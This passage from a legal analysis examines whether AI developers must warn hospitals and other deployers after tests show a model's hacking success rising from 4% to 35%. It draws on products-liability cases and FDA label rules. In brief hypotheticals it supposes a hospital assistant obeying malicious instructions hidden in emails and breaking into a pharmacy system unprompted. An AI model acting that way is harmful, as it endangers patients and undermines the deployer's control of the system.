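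| Identifiable people who are unaware | Met: the developer has billing records, and customers have seen only the 4% figure | Met, unless the rival's result is already common knowledge |
| A warning that can reach them and help | Met: the hospital can withhold or disconnect tools | Partly met: the email arrives, but the hospital can do little except take general care |
| Risk that justifies the burden | Probably met | Depends on how likely and how serious the danger is |

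The first condition concerns a risk of harm, but the developer has measured a capability, and it could argue that any risk comes from the tools the hospital chose. In the nearest precedent, a case about pumps and valves, New York's highest court held that a manufacturer must warn of foreseeable dangers from using its product with another company's, but only if the product needs the other one to work as intended (*In the Matter of Eighth Judicial District Asbestos Litigation*, Abdus-Salaam, 2016). Every model needs some surrounding software, but an assistant that looks things up does not need to be able to run programs. The developer could therefore fairly argue that its duty did not extend to the hospital's choice of tools.

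To apply the fourth condition, judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose one customer in 10,000 will suffer a $10 million attack that a warning would have prevented. With 20,000 customers, two attacks would cause $20 million in losses, while writing and sending a notice might cost $100,000. If the developer has only a suspicion and gives it a one-in-ten chance of being right, the expected saving drops to $2 million, which is still 20 times the cost of the notice.

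By this arithmetic, a developer should warn even on quite weak suspicions, but the arithmetic leaves out some drawbacks of warning. Attackers may read the notice, and if each suspicion has a one-in-ten chance of being right, nine in ten notices would be false alarms. If a week of testing could confirm or rule out the suspicion, a reasonable developer would usually test first, though perhaps not if attacks had already begun.

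Section 10 also requires harm to body or property. If an attacker uses the assistant to disable equipment and a patient dies, section 10 covers the death. If the attacker only copies medical records, the patients have lost their privacy but would have to sue on some other basis.

### Whether the warning would have helped

An injured person must also prove causation, meaning that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm. General Motors argued that a warning would have made no difference to Robert Comstock, because the car's owner already knew that the brakes had failed. Edwards rejected this argument because the owner took good care of the car, and an earlier warning would probably have led to a repair before the brakes failed.

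Proving what someone would have done with a warning they never received is often hard. Some courts therefore apply a heeding presumption: they presume that the person would have followed an adequate warning unless the defendant shows otherwise. Jacobson (2022), in *Danger! Danger! Will Robinson*, a guide for defence lawyers, counted 16 states that apply it in some form. The defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of the person's habits. In one Oklahoma case, a child lost part of his leg to a riding mower, and the manufacturer won by showing that the driver had not read any of the warnings it had supplied.

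A developer could look for similar evidence in the hospital's own files. If the hospital's technicians ignored the developer's last four security notices, a jury may doubt that they would have acted on a fifth. Jacobson points out that the presumption is hardest to rebut when the injured person has died, since lawyers can no longer question them about their habits. A developer could still use the hospital's emails and work orders after a patient's death.

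Whether a warning would have prevented the injury also depends on what it would have said. Jacobson distinguishes a use warning, which explains how to avoid a danger, from a risk warning, which describes a danger inherent in the product. It is easy to imagine a hospital obeying a use warning such as "Do not let the assistant run programs." If the warning were instead "The model is better at hacking than we reported," which is a risk warning, the hospital could consider it and still change nothing. In drug cases, some courts presume only that the doctor would have considered a risk warning, which does not prove that the patient would have avoided injury.

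The attacker's role also makes it harder to hold the developer liable, because a deliberate crime is more likely than carelessness to relieve the first wrongdoer of responsibility. General Motors was still potentially liable after the service manager's carelessness because it was foreseeable that someone would be careless with a car that had no brakes. The developer could hardly call attackers unforeseeable either, since its warning would have been about them.

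### States that limit or reject the duty

Most states require a warning about dangers that a manufacturer could discover after the sale, according to Lens, but the terms differ. Jacobson lists four states that have adopted section 10 as written (Alaska, Iowa, Massachusetts and Minnesota) and twelve more, including New York and New Jersey, whose duty is not expressly limited to hidden defects. Nine others impose a duty only for hidden defects. Jacobson lists nineteen under "no post-sale duty", but this group includes states whose courts had simply never supported one.

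The list may oversimplify by including California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, among the nineteen. The state's standard jury instructions include a negligence claim for failing to recall or retrofit a product after learning that it is dangerous.

The Pennsylvania case *DeSantis v. Frick* (1999) arose after a worker died from breathing ammonia that leaked from an industrial freezer. The Frick Company had sold the freezer in 1964. Other manufacturers had since begun fitting devices that made such leaks less likely, and Frick had not told its old customers about them. Judge Lally-Green declined to adopt section 10, partly because it would allow claims over products that had no defect when sold. The judge also objected that it would bring negligence reasoning into strict liability, but the state's Supreme Court has since relaxed the separation between the two.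 Pennsylvania does require a warning about a defect that existed at the time of sale. Its courts had already applied that duty to a helicopter maker that knew of a faulty oil pump.

Illinois courts likewise do not require manufacturers to warn of defects they first discover after the sale. The state's Supreme Court kept to this rule in *Jablonski v. Ford Motor Co.* (2011), the case of the 1993 Lincoln, but left open whether it might recognize a broader duty in future. Ford had developed a trunk liner and packing advice to protect fuel tanks in police cars and had told its fleet customers about them. The family argued that because Ford had warned some drivers, it had to warn the rest. The court disagreed because Ford had undertaken only to help the police. By the same reasoning, a developer that briefs a few large customers on a new risk would not automatically have to brief everyone else.

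Ohio's Supreme Court has taken almost the opposite position. Porter Wright's *Ohio Supreme Court considers manufacturers’ postmarket duty to warn consumers* reports that a justice who disagreed with the majority called it "merely fiction" to treat what Ford knew before a sale as irrelevant to a claim about warnings after it. A developer's doubts before release could therefore be essential to a claim in Illinois but irrelevant in Ohio.

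In states that require a defect at the time of sale, much would depend on when the capability became accessible. The hospital's patient could argue that the weights never changed, so the danger was present from the start, like the faulty pump in the helicopter. The developer could reply that the danger came from tools that did not exist at release. Pennsylvania does not hold a seller strictly liable if later changes made the product unsafe. Both arguments would have some merit, because a latent capability depends on both the weights and the tools.

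Even states with a duty to warn might not require anything more, such as a recall. Bexis (2024), who writes on the Drug & Device Law blog, collects decisions in which courts refused to make manufacturers recall products. A developer might therefore have to tell customers about a newly discovered capability without having to withdraw the model.

### Whether a capability can be a defect

Developers might object that a capability is not a defect, since the model is working and many customers want it. A California ruling from August 2026 gives this objection some support. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Justice Groban (2026) called proof of a defect essential to any products liability claim, whether in negligence or strict liability. The patients had taken an HIV drug that they conceded was not defective, and they sued its manufacturer, Gilead, for delaying another drug that they believed was safer.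 The court ruled for Gilead without deciding whether a drug manufacturer can ever be liable for harm from a drug with no defect.

The ruling does not protect a company that fails to warn of a danger. Under Groban's definition, a product is free of defects only if its labelling is too, and an inadequate warning makes the labelling defective. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* notes that drug manufacturers still face claims for failing to warn of known or reasonably knowable risks. This concession is somewhat more credible because the firm represented trade associations that supported Gilead.

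The objection is stronger when the developer learns of the capability only after release. Section 10 applies whether or not the product was defective at the time of sale, so the objection fails in states that follow that section, but it might succeed in Pennsylvania or Illinois. Developers could also argue that everyone knows AI models can write attack code, just as everyone knows knives cut. But a customer who knows this may still not know that the success rate has risen from 4% to 35%.

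### Product, service or speech

Section 10 applies to products, which the Restatement defines mainly as tangible goods, and not to services. A model that answers requests over the internet resembles a service in some respects. A developer might also argue that the US Constitution protects the model's words as speech.

Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, considered both arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia had sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including failure to warn. She treated the chatbot app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

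The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury tested these conclusions. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also settled several other families' suits in principle (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Conway's order may persuade other judges, but it does not bind them.

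Other suits, including *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, both filed in California in 2025, also concern people who talked to a chatbot themselves. The defendant ran the chatbot and could have warned them on screen. When a hospital uses a model, by contrast, the patient may never see it, and the developer would have to warn the hospital. That raises the separate question of whether warning a deployer is enough.

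If a court decided that a model was not a product, the patient could still sue for negligence. The Buick case was a negligence case, and a California statute imposes a basic duty of reasonable care on everyone. The speech argument is also weaker against a deployer's claim than against Garcia's. If a hospital sued because it never received a test result, its claim would rest on the developer's failure to share that result and would not depend on what the model wrote.

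### Negligence, products liability or strict liability

Legal scholars disagree about which kind of liability should govern AI. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Catherine Sharkey favours products liability, modelled on the regulation of medical devices. She expects lawsuits to bring out information about risks that regulators could use, and regulators' findings to inform the courts. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability because reasonable care may not be enough to make the most advanced systems safe. He would also allow punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, so that developers take account of disasters too large for them to pay for.

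Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it takes account of a model's benefits to people who never pay for it. He argues that products liability focuses too narrowly on consumers and may not reach published weights or models that a company uses only internally. He would make two changes in favour of injured people. The first would widen the developer's duty of care, so that people could recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The second would let a jury hear the case without further proof that the developer was careless if a model does something closely resembling a deliberate wrong or a crime, or clearly falls short of the safety people may legitimately expect. If the hospital's assistant broke into the pharmacy system unprompted, the patient might then not need to prove what the developer knew or failed to say.

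The choice between negligence and products liability matters less for warnings than the debate suggests. Section 10 itself requires a warning when a reasonable seller would give one, which is the test for negligence. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law* concludes that it no longer seems possible to deny that negligence principles control failure-to-warn cases. The main practical difference is that, under products liability, the patient must first persuade a court that the model is a product.

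Under Weil's proposal for strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm even if it had sent a perfect warning, so it would gain from a warning only if customers acted on it. Under negligence, a notice that nobody reads may still help the developer in court. Ramakrishnan cautions that the threat of liability can also discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing them.

The American Law Institute announced a project on the subject in 2024 and chose Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University to lead the drafting. They are writing principles to guide courts and legislatures because, as Geistfeld explains in the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, too few cases have been decided so far to restate the law. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage. Its principles could help the family of a patient who died in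 an attack on the hospital, but would not settle what the developer owes to patients whose records an attacker copied.

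## Whether warning the deployer is enough

In the hypothetical hospital case, the developer can warn the hospital group but cannot reach the patients, who would suffer most if an attack shut down the wards. Makers of drugs, chemicals and machine parts are often in the same position, so courts have worked out when warning an intermediary is enough. This depends mostly on what the intermediary knows about the danger and can do about it.

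### Doctors as intermediaries

Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer of prescription drugs or medical devices need not warn the patient if it has adequately warned the prescribing doctor. Judge John Minor Wisdom justified the rule in a 1974 vaccine case by pointing out that a doctor can weigh a drug's benefits and dangers for a particular patient.

In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), Justice O'Hern of the New Jersey Supreme Court traced the rule that a drug manufacturer need only warn the doctor to four premises. Judges had not wanted to interfere between doctor and patient, and they had believed that the doctor rather than the patient made the decision, that manufacturers could not reach patients, and that the information was too complex for patients. But Wyeth had advertised Norplant, a contraceptive implanted in the upper arm, on television and in magazines such as *Glamour*.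 The women who sued said the advertisements praised its convenience and never mentioned the pain or scarring that removal could cause. O'Hern reasoned that an industry spending $1.3 billion a year on advertising to patients could hardly claim to be unable to reach them. The court held that a manufacturer that markets a drug directly to patients must warn them too.

This exception for advertising has had limited support. Two of the New Jersey judges dissented, and a federal appeals court had recently applied the ordinary rule to Norplant under Texas law. Leon and Tape (2004) wrote in *Be Careful What You Wish For* that no other US court appeared to have followed New Jersey. Other exceptions apply where the doctor does little. Courts have required direct warnings at mass vaccination clinics, where no doctor assesses each patient, and Massachusetts requires them for oral contraceptives, which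 patients largely choose for themselves. Section 6(d) of the Restatement likewise requires a direct warning when the manufacturer has reason to know that health-care providers will not be able to reduce the risk.

In *Hollis v. Dow Corning Corp. et al* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada treated the duty to warn as owed to the consumer, and allowed a manufacturer to satisfy it through an intermediary only in exceptional circumstances. Susan Hollis had received silicone breast implants in 1983, and one ruptured within two years. Canadian Lawyer's *Duty to warn* explains that this exception applied because Dow Corning sold the implants only to physicians. The court still dismissed the company's appeal, with two judges dissenting. According to a summary on Case Brief Wiki, warning the doctor is enough only if the doctor ends up knowing roughly as much about the danger as the manufacturer does.

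That condition would be demanding for an AI developer. If it told the hospital only that the model's "cyber capabilities have increased", the hospital would still know much less than the developer. The notice would also have to give the 35% success rate and state the tools and running time used to achieve it.

Courts don't have to extend a rule about doctors to hospital software, and the comparison works for only some uses. If a doctor checks every treatment suggestion the assistant makes, the doctor is weighing the risk for each patient. If the assistant answers patients' questions at night and nobody reads the answers, the arrangement is closer to the vaccination clinic. Medical training doesn't help a doctor deal with the hacking risk. The hospital's technicians are the useful people to warn about it because they can disconnect the assistant from other systems, while a patient could do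 almost nothing with the same warning.

### Buyers who already know

Under the sophisticated user rule, a manufacturer need not warn trained people about a danger generally known in their trade. California's leading case, from 2008, concerned a certified air-conditioning technician who heated pipes containing refrigerant and released a harmful gas. Technicians had known of this danger for decades, so it made no difference whether he personally knew. An AI developer could use the rule for familiar weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in emails, but not for a test result its own researchers obtained last week, because deployers could not know about it yet.

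The bulk supplier rule protects companies that sell raw materials. A California appeals court set out the rule's conditions in a 1998 case against a supplier of silicone for breast implants. A supplier owes no duty to the consumer if the material is not inherently dangerous, a sophisticated buyer purchases it in bulk, the buyer substantially changes it, and the supplier has only a limited role in making the finished product. The silicone supplier won even though it knew what the silicone was for.

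A model behind an API fits these conditions badly because the deployer adds instructions and tools but doesn't change the weights, and the developer runs the model every time someone uses the product. Published weights fit better if the customer retrains them heavily, although the two sides would still argue over whether a model that can break into networks is inherently dangerous.

The rule most useful to a developer is the sophisticated intermediary rule, which the California Supreme Court adopted in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016). In the 1970s, Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled Johns-Manville's pipes and learned in 2011 that he had a fatal cancer. A jury assigned 18% of the fault to Special Electric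 and 49% to Johns-Manville. The trial judge then ruled for Special Electric, which had argued that it did not need to warn such an expert buyer.

The Supreme Court disagreed with the trial judge. Under its rule, the supplier must have given the buyer an adequate warning, or have known that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the *specific* danger. It must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn people further down the chain. The supplier has to prove all of this. Whether its reliance was reasonable depends on three factors:

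- how serious and how likely the harm is
- how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, given its knowledge, its reputation for care, its own legal duties and any commercial reason to keep quiet
- whether the supplier could have warned the users directly.

Johns-Manville had known since the 1930s that asbestos was dangerous, but no evidence showed that it knew how much worse crocidolite was. A Special Electric salesman had even told customers that crocidolite was safer than other kinds. The hospital group is in a similar position if it knows that AI models can write attack code but has seen only the 4% figure for this one. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) that the ruling could apply to many kinds of component supplier besides sellers of raw materials.

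Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, who agreed with the result, objected to excusing a supplier because its buyer "should be" aware of a danger. She pointed out that warning a direct buyer is a very small burden. If suppliers need not warn their buyers, each company in the chain can assume that the next one already knows, and the user may never hear of the danger. Her objection is stronger for a developer that can email every customer at once, because it has little to gain from guessing which of them are experts.

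### A hospital, a small firm and a reseller

Deployers differ so much that the same notice may be enough for one and useless to another. They could include the hospital group, a four-person software firm that sells a booking assistant to dentists, and a reseller that buys access to the model and sells it to 500 other businesses under its own brand.

| Rule | What the intermediary must know or do | Hospital group | Small software firm | Reseller |
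|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned intermediary | Understand the risk about as well as the maker and weigh it for each person | Possibly, where a doctor reviews the output | No | No |
| Sophisticated user | Belong to a trade that generally knows of the danger | For familiar weaknesses only | For familiar weaknesses only | For familiar weaknesses, but its customers may not know of them |
| Bulk supplier | Buy expertly and substantially change a material that is not inherently dangerous | Doubtful, since the weights stay the same | Doubtful, for the same reason | No, since it passes the model on unchanged |
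| Sophisticated intermediary | Know the specific danger and be likely to warn or protect others | Probably, after a detailed notice | Depends on its staff and incentives | Only if it forwards notices reliably |

Warning the deployer is most likely to be enough for the hospital group, because it has technicians and controls what the assistant can access. In an earlier California case that *Webb* discusses, a ski binding maker told a rental shop which boots were incompatible with its bindings and how to recognize and treat those boots. The maker had no practical way to reach individual skiers, and the court held that warning the shop was enough. A notice telling the hospital group which tools to disconnect would be similarly practical.

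The software firm may not understand a test report, and it has a commercial reason to keep quiet if dentists might cancel. It could still follow a short instruction to turn off a particular tool, which would probably prevent more harm here than a detailed account of the evidence. The firm may need the details later, when a dentist asks why the tool has gone.

The reseller cannot protect anyone by changing its own systems, because the risk arises in products that its 500 customers have built. A notice to the reseller helps only if the reseller passes it on to those customers. Under *Webb*, a supplier of something extremely dangerous may have to ask how the buyer handles warnings, and it cannot ignore known signs that the buyer will fail to pass them on. A developer that sends notices to a reseller's billing department and never asks what happens to them would struggle to show that it reasonably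 relied on the reseller to warn its customers.

### When the model is a component

A deployer often sells a product in which the model is one of many parts. Section 5 of the Restatement protects component makers from liability for the finished product, with two exceptions. A component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. The drafters thought it unreasonable to expect a component maker to follow every product that might contain its part.

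The first exception matters most for latent capabilities. A dangerous component without an adequate warning is itself defective, so a developer could not avoid a duty to disclose its model's dangers by calling the model a component. The second exception might apply to a developer whose engineers helped the hospital connect the assistant to its records.

Deciding who must warn is harder when two parts that look harmless become dangerous together. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) concerned pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work as intended. The manufacturers delivered much of this equipment without asbestos, and the Navy added the asbestos later. Two veterans developed cancer, and their families sued the manufacturers for failing to warn.

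Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six of the nine justices, rejected both of the simple answers. If manufacturers had to warn about every foreseeable combination, they would have to imagine countless uses and would bury users in warnings. If they never had to warn about parts that others added, a company could stay silent about a danger that it knew its product would create. The court instead required a warning when three conditions hold:

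1. The product requires the other part.
2. The manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses.
3. The manufacturer has no reason to believe that users will realize this.

A product "requires" a part if it would be useless without it, if the manufacturer directs customers to add it, or if the manufacturer originally supplied a similar part knowing it would need replacing. The court limited the rule to maritime cases, but New York applies much the same test to cases on land.

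Suppose the hospital's model is dangerous only inside a scaffold that gives it tools and long running times. The model does not need that particular scaffold, so the first condition fails if an unrelated company invented it. The condition is easier to meet if the developer instructs customers to use the scaffold. The second condition depends on how the harm happens. An assistant that obeys a malicious message while sorting the hospital's email is dangerous in its intended use, whereas one that attacks a network on the orders of a criminal with a stolen password is dangerous through misuse. The third condition is probably met, because customers have seen only the 4% figure.

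Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, predicted that the word "required" would cause trouble, and asked whether it would cover a part that was merely the best or preferred choice. This problem is serious for scaffolds, since a model may work in a dozen of them but far better in one. Gorsuch would have kept the older rule, under which manufacturers warn only about their own products. He wrote that someone who buys a butcher's knife may expect a warning about knives but not about undercooked meat.

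Yet even Gorsuch's rule might require the developer to warn deployers. The 35% figure describes what its own model did in a test, much as a warning about sharpness describes the knife. The developer could give customers that result without assessing every scaffold they might use. The asbestos comparison can also be reversed, so that the deployer's product is the pump and the model is the asbestos. Gorsuch treated it as undisputed that the companies supplying the asbestos had to warn about its known dangers, although Kavanaugh wrote only that a parts manufacturer might have such a duty in certain circumstances. A court's choice between the two comparisons could therefore decide the case. If the model performs dangerously in tests with several different scaffolds, it makes more sense to treat the danger as the model's own.

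### Copies and modified versions

A developer that publishes weights may have no contact with the people using them. Some download an exact copy from another company, and others use a version that a stranger has fine-tuned. The closest precedent is the California Supreme Court's *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017). In 2007, doctors gave a pregnant woman generic terbutaline to delay labour. Her twins developed serious neurological problems, and the family claimed that the drug had caused them and that its label should have mentioned the risk. Novartis had made only the brand-name version, Brethine, and had sold the rights to it in 2001.

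Federal law required generic manufacturers to copy the brand-name label exactly, so any omission from the brand-name label was repeated on the generic ones. The court therefore held that a brand-name manufacturer owes a duty of care to people who take the generic version. This duty adds no cost, because the manufacturer already has to write an adequate label for its own customers. Novartis warned that the ruling would make manufacturers insurers of the whole market and fill labels with speculative risks. The court replied that Novartis could not point to any surge in such warnings since 2008, when a lower California court first recognized this liability.

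The decision settled only whether the family could bring the claim, and most other courts have refused to recognize such a duty. According to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *California Supreme Court Recognizes “Innovator Liability”*, the judges were unanimous about users of generics but split 4–3 over whether Novartis could still be liable after selling the drug.

An exact copy of a published model resembles a generic drug in that it has the same weights and may come with the same system card. But no rule like the one for generic drugs stops the company distributing the copy from adding its own warning. The California court stressed that only the brand-name manufacturer could strengthen the label on its own. It distinguished its 2012 decision in favour of pump and valve makers, who had no control over other companies' asbestos parts. It also pointed out that drug companies receive a patent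 monopoly in return for their burdens. A developer that gives its weights away has no such monopoly, so on these grounds it has a better defence than Novartis did.

A developer's defence is weaker if people are relying on what it wrote. Under another Restatement rule that the family cited, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm to third parties who could be expected to suffer from it. California's courts had applied this rule to a school district that wrote a misleadingly favourable reference for a former employee, who then molested a student at his next school, even though the student had never seen the letter. If a developer leaves the 4% figure on its website after measuring 35%, a patient might make a similar argument. The developer could answer that 4% was accurate for the test it described, so much would depend on whether the card stated those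 conditions clearly.

Responsibility is harder to assign for fine-tuned copies. Under the *T.H.* ruling, a brand-name manufacturer is not liable when a generic company makes the drug badly or promotes it for a use that conflicts with the label. By analogy, a developer should be responsible for dangers already present in its model's weights but not for skills that someone else added. Suppose the original model succeeds in 35% of attempts and a fine-tuned copy succeeds in 60% with the same tools and time. The developer could warn about the 35% success rate, but it might not know that the copy exists. Part of the 25-point increase may come from ability that the original already had and further training brought out, so the two rates can't be used to divide responsibility exactly.

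The drug cases suggest a practical way to warn unknown users. To correct terbutaline's label, Novartis did not need to know who would take the drug. A developer can likewise correct the system card and post a notice wherever it publishes the weights, which takes almost no extra work if it has already written to its paying customers. Because attackers can also read the notice, the developer has good reason to leave out instructions for reproducing the result, but less reason to leave the old figure uncorrected.

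### Control and the wider view

Many of these rules place responsibility on whoever can most easily prevent the harm. Sharkey observes that judges have repeatedly expanded products liability on this reasoning, which economists call the search for the cheapest cost avoider. With AI, the deployer is often best placed to prevent harm because it chooses the tools, users and data. Gorsuch added that companies have less incentive to perform a duty when they share it with others.

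Riegler and colleagues also appeal to control when they argue that the builder of a scaffold should assess the whole system. They draw on a 2023 study in which Cobbe, Veale and Singh argued that responsibility in AI supply chains should follow actual control, regardless of contract terms. Cobbe and colleagues also described an "accountability horizon", meaning that each company can see its immediate suppliers and customers but little beyond them. As a result, there may be no single company with both the knowledge and the control needed to prevent a harm.

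The main reply to the argument from control is that a developer can see patterns that no single deployer can. Suppose that one deployment in 10,000 reveals a dangerous new behaviour each month. The hospital group would wait more than 800 years, on average, to see it once. A developer with 20,000 customers would have about two cases a month, if it could recognize them in its records or customers reported them. The hospital group cannot disconnect the tool in time if it has never heard about the other cases.

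This reply supports a duty to share information more than a duty to assess every customer's system. It is strongest for models behind an API. A developer that publishes its weights may not see any of the model's uses, and a reseller can serve hundreds of products through one account without the developer seeing them. Another study that Riegler and colleagues cite proposes that developers disclose more where the companies downstream have less control. A reseller has little control over its customers' products, so the developer could require it by contract to forward safety notices within a few days and confirm that it has done so. The developer could use those confirmations to help prove reasonable reliance in court, and could tell from a missing one which customers it still had to reach.

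## How drug labels are changed after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the exact wording of a prescription drug's label before the drug goes on sale. The manufacturer must then keep the label accurate for as long as it sells the drug. FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) describes the label as written for health-care practitioners. Doctors use the label much as deployers use a system card, and the rules for correcting it have been applied for decades.

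### What trials miss

Drug trials are too small and too short to reveal every side effect. Most of the main trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common*. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000. A trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only an 18% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰). If 100,000 people took the drug after approval, about 20 of them would suffer liver failure. The FDA has written that wider and longer use gives it a first chance to learn about "rare, latent, and long-term effects".

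To measure how often serious problems emerge after approval, Downing and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. The medical reporter Janet Fricker gives their main results. They found 123 safety events: 61 new boxed warnings, which are the most prominent kind, 59 public safety announcements and three withdrawals from the market. Within ten years of approval, 30.8% of the medicines had at least one event. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years.

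Those figures leave out ordinary additions to a label's warnings, which are more common. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* counted them for 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on limited evidence. It found at least one safety action for 36 (69.2%), after a median of 2.2 years. Only six (11.5%) received a new boxed warning, so the difference from Downing's result may come largely from what each study counted. A drug may get a later warning because more people took it or their doctors watched them more closely, so a warning does not prove that the FDA approved the drug carelessly.

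### Collecting reports

A manufacturer cannot correct its label until it learns of a problem. *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, therefore requires manufacturers to review reports of harm from any source, including unpublished papers, whether or not anyone thinks the drug was to blame. These include reports of overdoses and of the drug failing to work.

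A drug's manufacturer must report any serious and unexpected adverse event to the FDA within 15 calendar days of learning of it, and investigate it promptly. Deaths and hospital stays count as serious. An event is unexpected if the label does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. If the label lists only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is unexpected. By analogy, a 35% success rate at breaking into networks would be unexpected for the invented hospital group, because its model's system card reports 4%.

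Manufacturers include most other events in reports they file every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the manufacturer fails to keep records or send reports. A manufacturer can report an event without admitting that the drug caused it, which removes one reason to stay silent.

### Evidence short of proof

Sick people often get worse for reasons unrelated to their medicine, so the manufacturer has to judge which reports of harm justify a warning. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 201.57* (2017) requires a warning as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" between the drug and a significant hazard, even without proof of causation.

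FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) suggests seven things to consider when judging whether a drug causes a problem. Three are the number of reports, how soon after taking the drug patients fell ill, and whether the problem stopped when they stopped taking it and returned when they resumed. The other four are whether treated patients had the problem more often than a comparison group, whether larger doses made it more likely, whether it fits the drug's known effects on the body, and whether related drugs cause it. The guidance sets no minimum score, so two careful companies could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

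Sometimes a label should warn of a reaction that nobody has yet seen in patients taking the drug. The FDA gives the example of a drug that strongly disturbs the heart's electrical cycle in a way known to lead to a dangerous irregular heartbeat. The label should warn of the irregular heartbeat and should usually state that it has not been seen in patients taking this drug. Similarly, if a rival's comparable model had passed a hacking test, an AI developer could tell customers that it expects its own model to pass but has not yet confirmed this.

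### Changing the label without waiting

A manufacturer usually needs the FDA's approval before it changes a label. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* makes an exception for adding or strengthening a warning. The manufacturer can start using the new text once the FDA receives it. The agency then reviews the text and may reject it. The exception does not cover the highlights, a short summary at the top of the label. Any boxed warning must also appear there, so the manufacturer needs approval before adding one.

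The label change must reflect "newly acquired information". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011) includes in this term new analyses of data the FDA already has, if they reveal a risk that is different, more severe or more frequent than earlier submissions showed. For example, ten injuries reported over ten years may look like unrelated accidents until the company studies them together, and that analysis can count as newly acquired information.

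FDA (2008) also made clear that a company may use the exception only if it has sufficient evidence of a causal association. The consumer group Public Citizen had objected to this standard in its *Letter on the Ability of Drug Companies to Add Safety Warnings*. The group expected companies to use the standard as an excuse for delay, and it saw no reason why a company should need as much evidence to be allowed to warn without approval as to be required to warn. This objection is strong because a company with thin but worrying evidence has to wait for the FDA, even if it wants to warn doctors immediately.

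Before 2007, the FDA could not order a manufacturer to change a drug's label. That year, Congress let the agency require changes based on safety information that emerges after approval, but left manufacturers responsible for keeping their labels up to date.

### Four forms of warning

A drug company can warn doctors in several ways, depending on how serious the danger is and what a doctor can do about it. A boxed warning, printed in bold inside a border, is for the most serious dangers, especially those that may kill or seriously injure. A contraindication identifies patients or situations for which the drug should not be used. The label's warnings and precautions section covers other significant dangers and the care a doctor should take, such as ordering regular blood tests. The company can also send doctors a letter so that they learn of something new before they next read the label.

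The last column below imagines what the hospital group's developer might send in each case.

| Form | When a drug company uses it | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | The danger is so grave that a doctor must consider it before prescribing, or careful use can prevent serious harm | A notice at the top of the system card that the model broke into test networks in 35% of attempts |
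| Contraindication | The risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit | "Do not let the model run programs on a network that controls medical equipment" |
| Warning or precaution | There is reasonable evidence of a significant danger | The 35% figure, the tools and running time behind it, and ways to reduce the risk |
| Letter to doctors | Doctors need new information promptly | An email to all 20,000 customers about the revised card |

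A contraindication needs stronger evidence than a warning. The FDA accepts a contraindication for a danger that nobody has observed only if data such as animal studies, and not just theory, support it. The agency also asks manufacturers to avoid empty phrases such as "use with caution" and undefined words such as "rare", and to give a number and a specific action where they can.

Drug warnings come in several grades, so a company can start with a mild one and strengthen it as evidence accumulates. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, a study of one family of biological drugs, counted 19 boxed warnings added after approval. For 14 of them, the label had already carried a lesser warning about the same danger. The median time between the two warnings was 3.61 years, so many patients took these drugs while the labels understated the danger.

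### Diana Levine's arm

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the manufacturer, rather than the FDA, is responsible if a label the agency approved turns out to be inadequate.

Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to her local clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant gave her Phenergan, Wyeth's drug for nausea, by IV push, a method of injecting a drug directly into a vein. Phenergan causes irreversible gangrene if it enters an artery. It entered one of Levine's arteries, and doctors amputated her right hand and then her forearm.

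The clinic could have almost eliminated the risk by adding the drug to a bag of saline dripping into the vein. Saline does not flow properly if the tube is in the wrong place, so staff can discover the mistake before they give the drug. Wyeth's label for Phenergan mentioned gangrene and amputation, and recommended injecting such drugs through the tubing of a working drip. But it had no specific warning about IV push, which made these injuries much more likely.

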